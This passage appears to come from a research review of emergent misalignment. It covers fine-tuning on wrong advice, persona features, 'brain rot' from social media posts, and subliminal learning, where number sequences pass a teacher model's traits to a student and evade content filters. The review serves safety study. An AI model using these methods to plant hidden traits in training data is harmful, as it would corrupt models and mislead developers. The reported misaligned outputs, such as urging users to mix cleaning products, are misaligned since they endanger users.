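*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect with bad advice. The researchers had GPT-4o write correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers to questions in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning on correct answers did not.

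Training on subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong ones, which is hard to explain if the effect depends on how bad the answers are. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd answers, which the researchers counted as incoherent instead of misaligned.

Other models respond in the same way. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

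Good examples can dilute the effect. In the OpenAI study, misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were wrong, but for code it took 75%. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models trained half on bad advice and half on ordinary conversations. Five of them showed negligible misalignment, and the sixth gave misaligned answers 18% of the time.

Even training on correct, harmless answers can make a model slightly more likely to give harmful ones. *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* fine-tuned GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, on 200 harmless answers with a toilet theme. In one example, the user asks what one might find on a pavement and the assistant answers "Dog poo". The resulting model occasionally gave harmful answers, such as encouraging the user to mix household cleaning products, and did so more often than a model trained on ordinary answers to the same questions.

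The author points out that this comparison is flawed because the toilet answers were about twice as surprising to the model at the start of training, and so changed it more. But surprise alone doesn't explain the result. A commenter rewrote the answers in mystical language and found that they were even more surprising to the model but caused less harm.

*Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* describes a related experiment that changed only the register, by training a model on factual answers with swearing added. The model became ruder, but mostly in harmless ways that suit a person who swears a lot. The automatic judge still rated many harmless answers as misaligned, even after the author told it to ignore profanity. Of the 75 answers with the worst ratings, the author found only 10 that were clearly malicious. The ratings partly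 reflected register rather than values, so some reported rates of misalignment may be too high when the training data also changes a model's style.

The author planned to repeat the experiment with African American Language. Hofmann and colleagues found that models associate that dialect with negative traits, so teaching an assistant to write in it could conceivably change the assistant's values as well as its grammar.

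A model can also learn behavior that is appropriate in one context and repeat it where it is inappropriate. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) trained models only on responses that were appropriate in their context, then tested the models in contexts where the same behavior was inappropriate. On questions about gender equality, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%, depending on the model.

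### Evidence for a change of character

The OpenAI researchers looked for signs that GPT-4o had adopted a character. Using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal signals into simpler features, they searched for features that fine-tuning on wrong answers had strengthened. One responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them. Several other influential features concerned sarcasm.

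Rewarding o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers also made it misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy" persona. The model had no examples of bad answers to imitate, so copying another author's text can't be the whole explanation.

A model trained on insecure code can adopt a whole character rather than just learn to write insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) found that a model can learn the narrow habit alone if the training penalizes wider changes. But the general solution fits the training data better and is more robust to disturbance, so ordinary training tends to find it.

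The character a model learns from bad data is not always consistent. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained a model on six kinds of bad data. Some versions that behaved harmfully described themselves as misaligned, while others described themselves as aligned. The second pattern doesn't fit the explanation that the model adopts a single, knowingly villainous character.

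Other researchers doubt that the models acquire bad values. According to *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, the insecure-code model's answers read much more like a human's than GPT-4o's do, as if fine-tuning had removed the assistant's restraint. But Betley and colleagues found that their models usually still refused openly harmful requests, and that models trained to comply with such requests did not show the same broad misalignment. Losing restraint and becoming misaligned therefore seem to be different changes.

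The training method may also contribute. Many of these experiments use LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small add-on whose size depends on a setting called the rank. In *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, Cundy (2025) found the most misalignment at intermediate ranks, around 50, and suggests that LoRA's constraints push the model toward a general change. Those constraints can't be necessary for misalignment, because *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports misalignment of up to 36% in a Qwen model whose weights were all trainable.

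*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. The OpenAI study had reported that a few hundred good examples could reverse the misalignment. Rao and colleagues saw similarly rapid recoveries, but these largely disappeared once they controlled for response length.

### Errors that people made

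In most of these experiments, researchers instructed a language model to write the bad examples. Quality filters mostly deal with ordinary flaws in human writing, so the OpenAI researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on human data: vulnerable functions from public software, poor answers to math questions, and questions and answers that lacked context or broke OpenAI's rules. They compared these with better human examples.

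Many of the resulting models became incoherent. Those that stayed coherent gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time, whichever dataset they had trained on. Flawed data produced only slightly more misalignment than good data, and did not do so consistently. The toxic persona feature was hardly active.

The inferred-character explanation would predict this, because a programmer who overlooks a security hole has made a mistake, which reveals little about their intentions. But human text also differs from GPT-4o's own writing, which may be why training on it made the models incoherent. The researchers don't rule out that a more clearly malicious set of human examples would cause emergent misalignment.

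*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced the features behind emergent misalignment to web documents about villains, domination and harmful agency. Training on those human-written documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but training on artificial questions and answers with the same content did. The text's format, in which an assistant answers a user, therefore seems to matter as well as its subject.

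### Junk posts and "brain rot"

Social media posts are closer to what a quality filter removes. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested whether they damage a model, using a million public posts from Twitter (now X) and two definitions of junk:

- By engagement, junk is a post of fewer than 30 tokens with more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes. The control posts have more than 100 tokens and no engagement.
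- By semantic quality, junk is a post that GPT-4o-mini judges to be superficial or written to grab attention, such as clickbait or a conspiracy theory. The control posts are those it rates as high quality. It agreed with three graduate students 76% of the time.

The researchers continued training four finished models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on junk or control posts. The engagement datasets had about 1.2 million tokens each. All the models were then briefly trained in the same way to follow instructions. The table shows results for the largest, Llama 3 8B. All scores run from 0 to 100, and a higher risk score means the model followed harmful instructions more often.

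| Measure | No posts | Long, ignored posts | Short, popular posts | High-quality posts | Low-quality posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science, with reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 | 76.6 | 67.7 |
| Long-context tasks | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 | 93.8 | 86.2 |
| Risk (AdvBench) | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 | 83.8 | 84.4 |
| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 | 25.8 | 46.1 |
| Narcissism | 33.5 | 21.9 | 47.0 | 24.2 | 20.9 |
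| Agreeableness | 75.6 | 75.3 | 64.3 | 70.6 | 82.0 |

Both kinds of junk reduced capability. In mixtures of popular and control posts, accuracy on the science questions fell as the share of junk rose, from 72.1% with no junk to 69.3% with half and 57.2% with only junk. Most errors occurred when the models skipped some or all of their reasoning. Further training on 50,000 instructions recovered only part of the loss.

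The evidence on values is weaker. Training on high-quality posts raised the AdvBench risk score by 22 points, and training on low-quality posts raised it by only 0.6 points more. Popular posts made a larger difference, but much of that came from their length. When the researchers selected posts by length alone, training on short posts produced a risk score 28.6 points higher than training on long ones. When they selected by popularity alone, the gap was 6.4 points.

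The Brain Rot models also lost capability, and the results don't separate the effects of that loss from misalignment. A model that followed harmful instructions more often may have become less able to recognize that they were harmful. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark for emergent misalignment, excludes bad answers that result from lost capability.

The personality scores are harder still to interpret. They come from TRAIT, a multiple-choice test based on human questionnaires. Xing and colleagues defend it because its questions are about what to do in concrete situations and don't rely on self-description. That is an improvement, but picking an option is still not the same as acting. The underlying questionnaires were also validated on people, and answers that correlate in people may not correlate in a model.

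The control results are also a reason for caution. Training on long, ignored posts raised the psychopathy score from 2.2 to 39.7. Switching to junk raised it to 75.7, a slightly smaller increase. Under the other definition of junk, the score was 25.8 with no junk, 9.3 with 80% junk and 46.1 with only junk. A stable trait that responded to data quality would not vary this erratically. Part of the rise could come from a damaged model choosing options more or less at random, although guessing would be unlikely to produce a score of 75.7 if half the options were harmless.

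Across all four models, the researchers treat a standardized difference above 0.3 as a meaningful effect. For two independent groups of four, the standard error of such a difference is about

$$\sqrt{\frac14+\frac14}\approx0.7.$$

Using the same four models in both groups makes the comparison more precise, but four models are still very few. The researchers report that the effect persists in larger models, but it may look different in a frontier model, especially since emergent misalignment changes so much with size.

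### Traits passed on through number sequences

Training data can also carry a preference without any flaw at all. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
2. Delete every answer that contains anything but correctly formatted numbers.
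3. Fine-tune a "student" model on the rest, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student for its favorite animal.

The student names cats more often after training only on numbers from the teacher. Cloud and colleagues found similar transmission through filtered code and written reasoning, but only when the teacher and student started from the same model.

A short calculation suggests why the shared start matters. Suppose the teacher's parameters differ from the common starting point by a small change $\delta$, which gives it the trait. On some set of inputs, its outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\delta$, where $J$ describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the parameters. One training step of size $\eta$ toward the teacher's outputs changes the student's parameters by

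$$\Delta=\eta J^{\top}J\delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta\cdot\Delta=\eta\lVert J\delta\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

The student never moves away from the teacher's change, even if the inputs have nothing to do with the trait. If the two models start from different parameters, their outputs differ for many other reasons and the result no longer holds. The calculation covers one small step and doesn't determine how far the student moves. It also applies only loosely to a teacher that got its trait from an instruction, since the instruction didn't change the teacher's parameters.

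In a related experiment, Betley and colleagues trained ordinary GPT-4o on nearly 15,000 number sequences from a version of GPT-4o instructed to be evil. The trained model showed misalignment, mostly when the test questions resembled the training examples in format. The sequences contained visible traces of the evil instruction, since they often included 666 and 911.

Subliminal learning seems to be fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers before training and 50.4% afterward, at the best LoRA rank they tried. That result required using the same system prompt, which tells the model it is Qwen, in both training and testing. When they left the prompt out of testing, the rate was 12.9%. The effect also disappeared when they trained all the model's parameters instead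 of using LoRA. They couldn't run the same checks on OpenAI's models, where Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

Even a fragile effect shows that a dataset can pass any check of its accuracy, style or content and still change a model's preferences. The sequences do contain a trace, in the numbers that teacher and student would have predicted differently. Nief and colleagues cite work in which excluding those numbers from training removed the effect. But finding them requires both models, so a filter that checks only the text cannot identify them.

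### What carries over to pretraining

All of this evidence comes from changing finished or nearly finished models. Even the "continual pretraining" in the Brain Rot study trained existing assistants on a relatively tiny amount of extra text. None of these experiments pretrained two models on data that differed only in how much flawed work it contained.

The effect may be smaller in pretraining. In fine-tuning, every bad answer comes from the assistant, so all the examples are evidence about one character. Pretraining text comes from millions of people, and a bug in a stranger's program implies little about how an assistant should behave. Any one kind of flaw would also appear in a far smaller share of the data than the 25% to 75% that the OpenAI researchers needed to produce the effect.

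Pretraining still matters, because models probably learn the characters that fine-tuning later brings out during pretraining. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen base model on insecure code and found that it became misaligned too, so post-training can't be the only source. They caution that the exact misalignment rates are unreliable, because the base model answered everything in code and some answers were both insecure and malicious. If Vetter and colleagues have traced the characters correctly, stories about villains contribute more to these characters than buggy programs do. This would fit the finding that portrayals of AI in pretraining data affect a model's choices.

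However, changing those portrayals did not protect models against bad fine-tuning. When Tice and colleagues trained their four models further on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, all four became misaligned, including the one pretrained on stories of well-behaved AI.

Subliminal learning is unlikely when a developer pretrains a new model on text written by an older one, because the new model starts from random parameters. It is more likely when a developer fine-tunes a model on the output of a closely related model, as companies often do to save work.

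Checking fine-tuning examples one at a time is not enough. Qureshi, summarizing an interview with Owain Evans, who co-discovered emergent misalignment, notes that the effect can arise even when every example looks harmless. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) therefore has a language model assess the whole dataset before training. The model judges, among other things, whether the data teaches a coherent bad character or just contains isolated errors, which an ordinary quality score doesn't distinguish.
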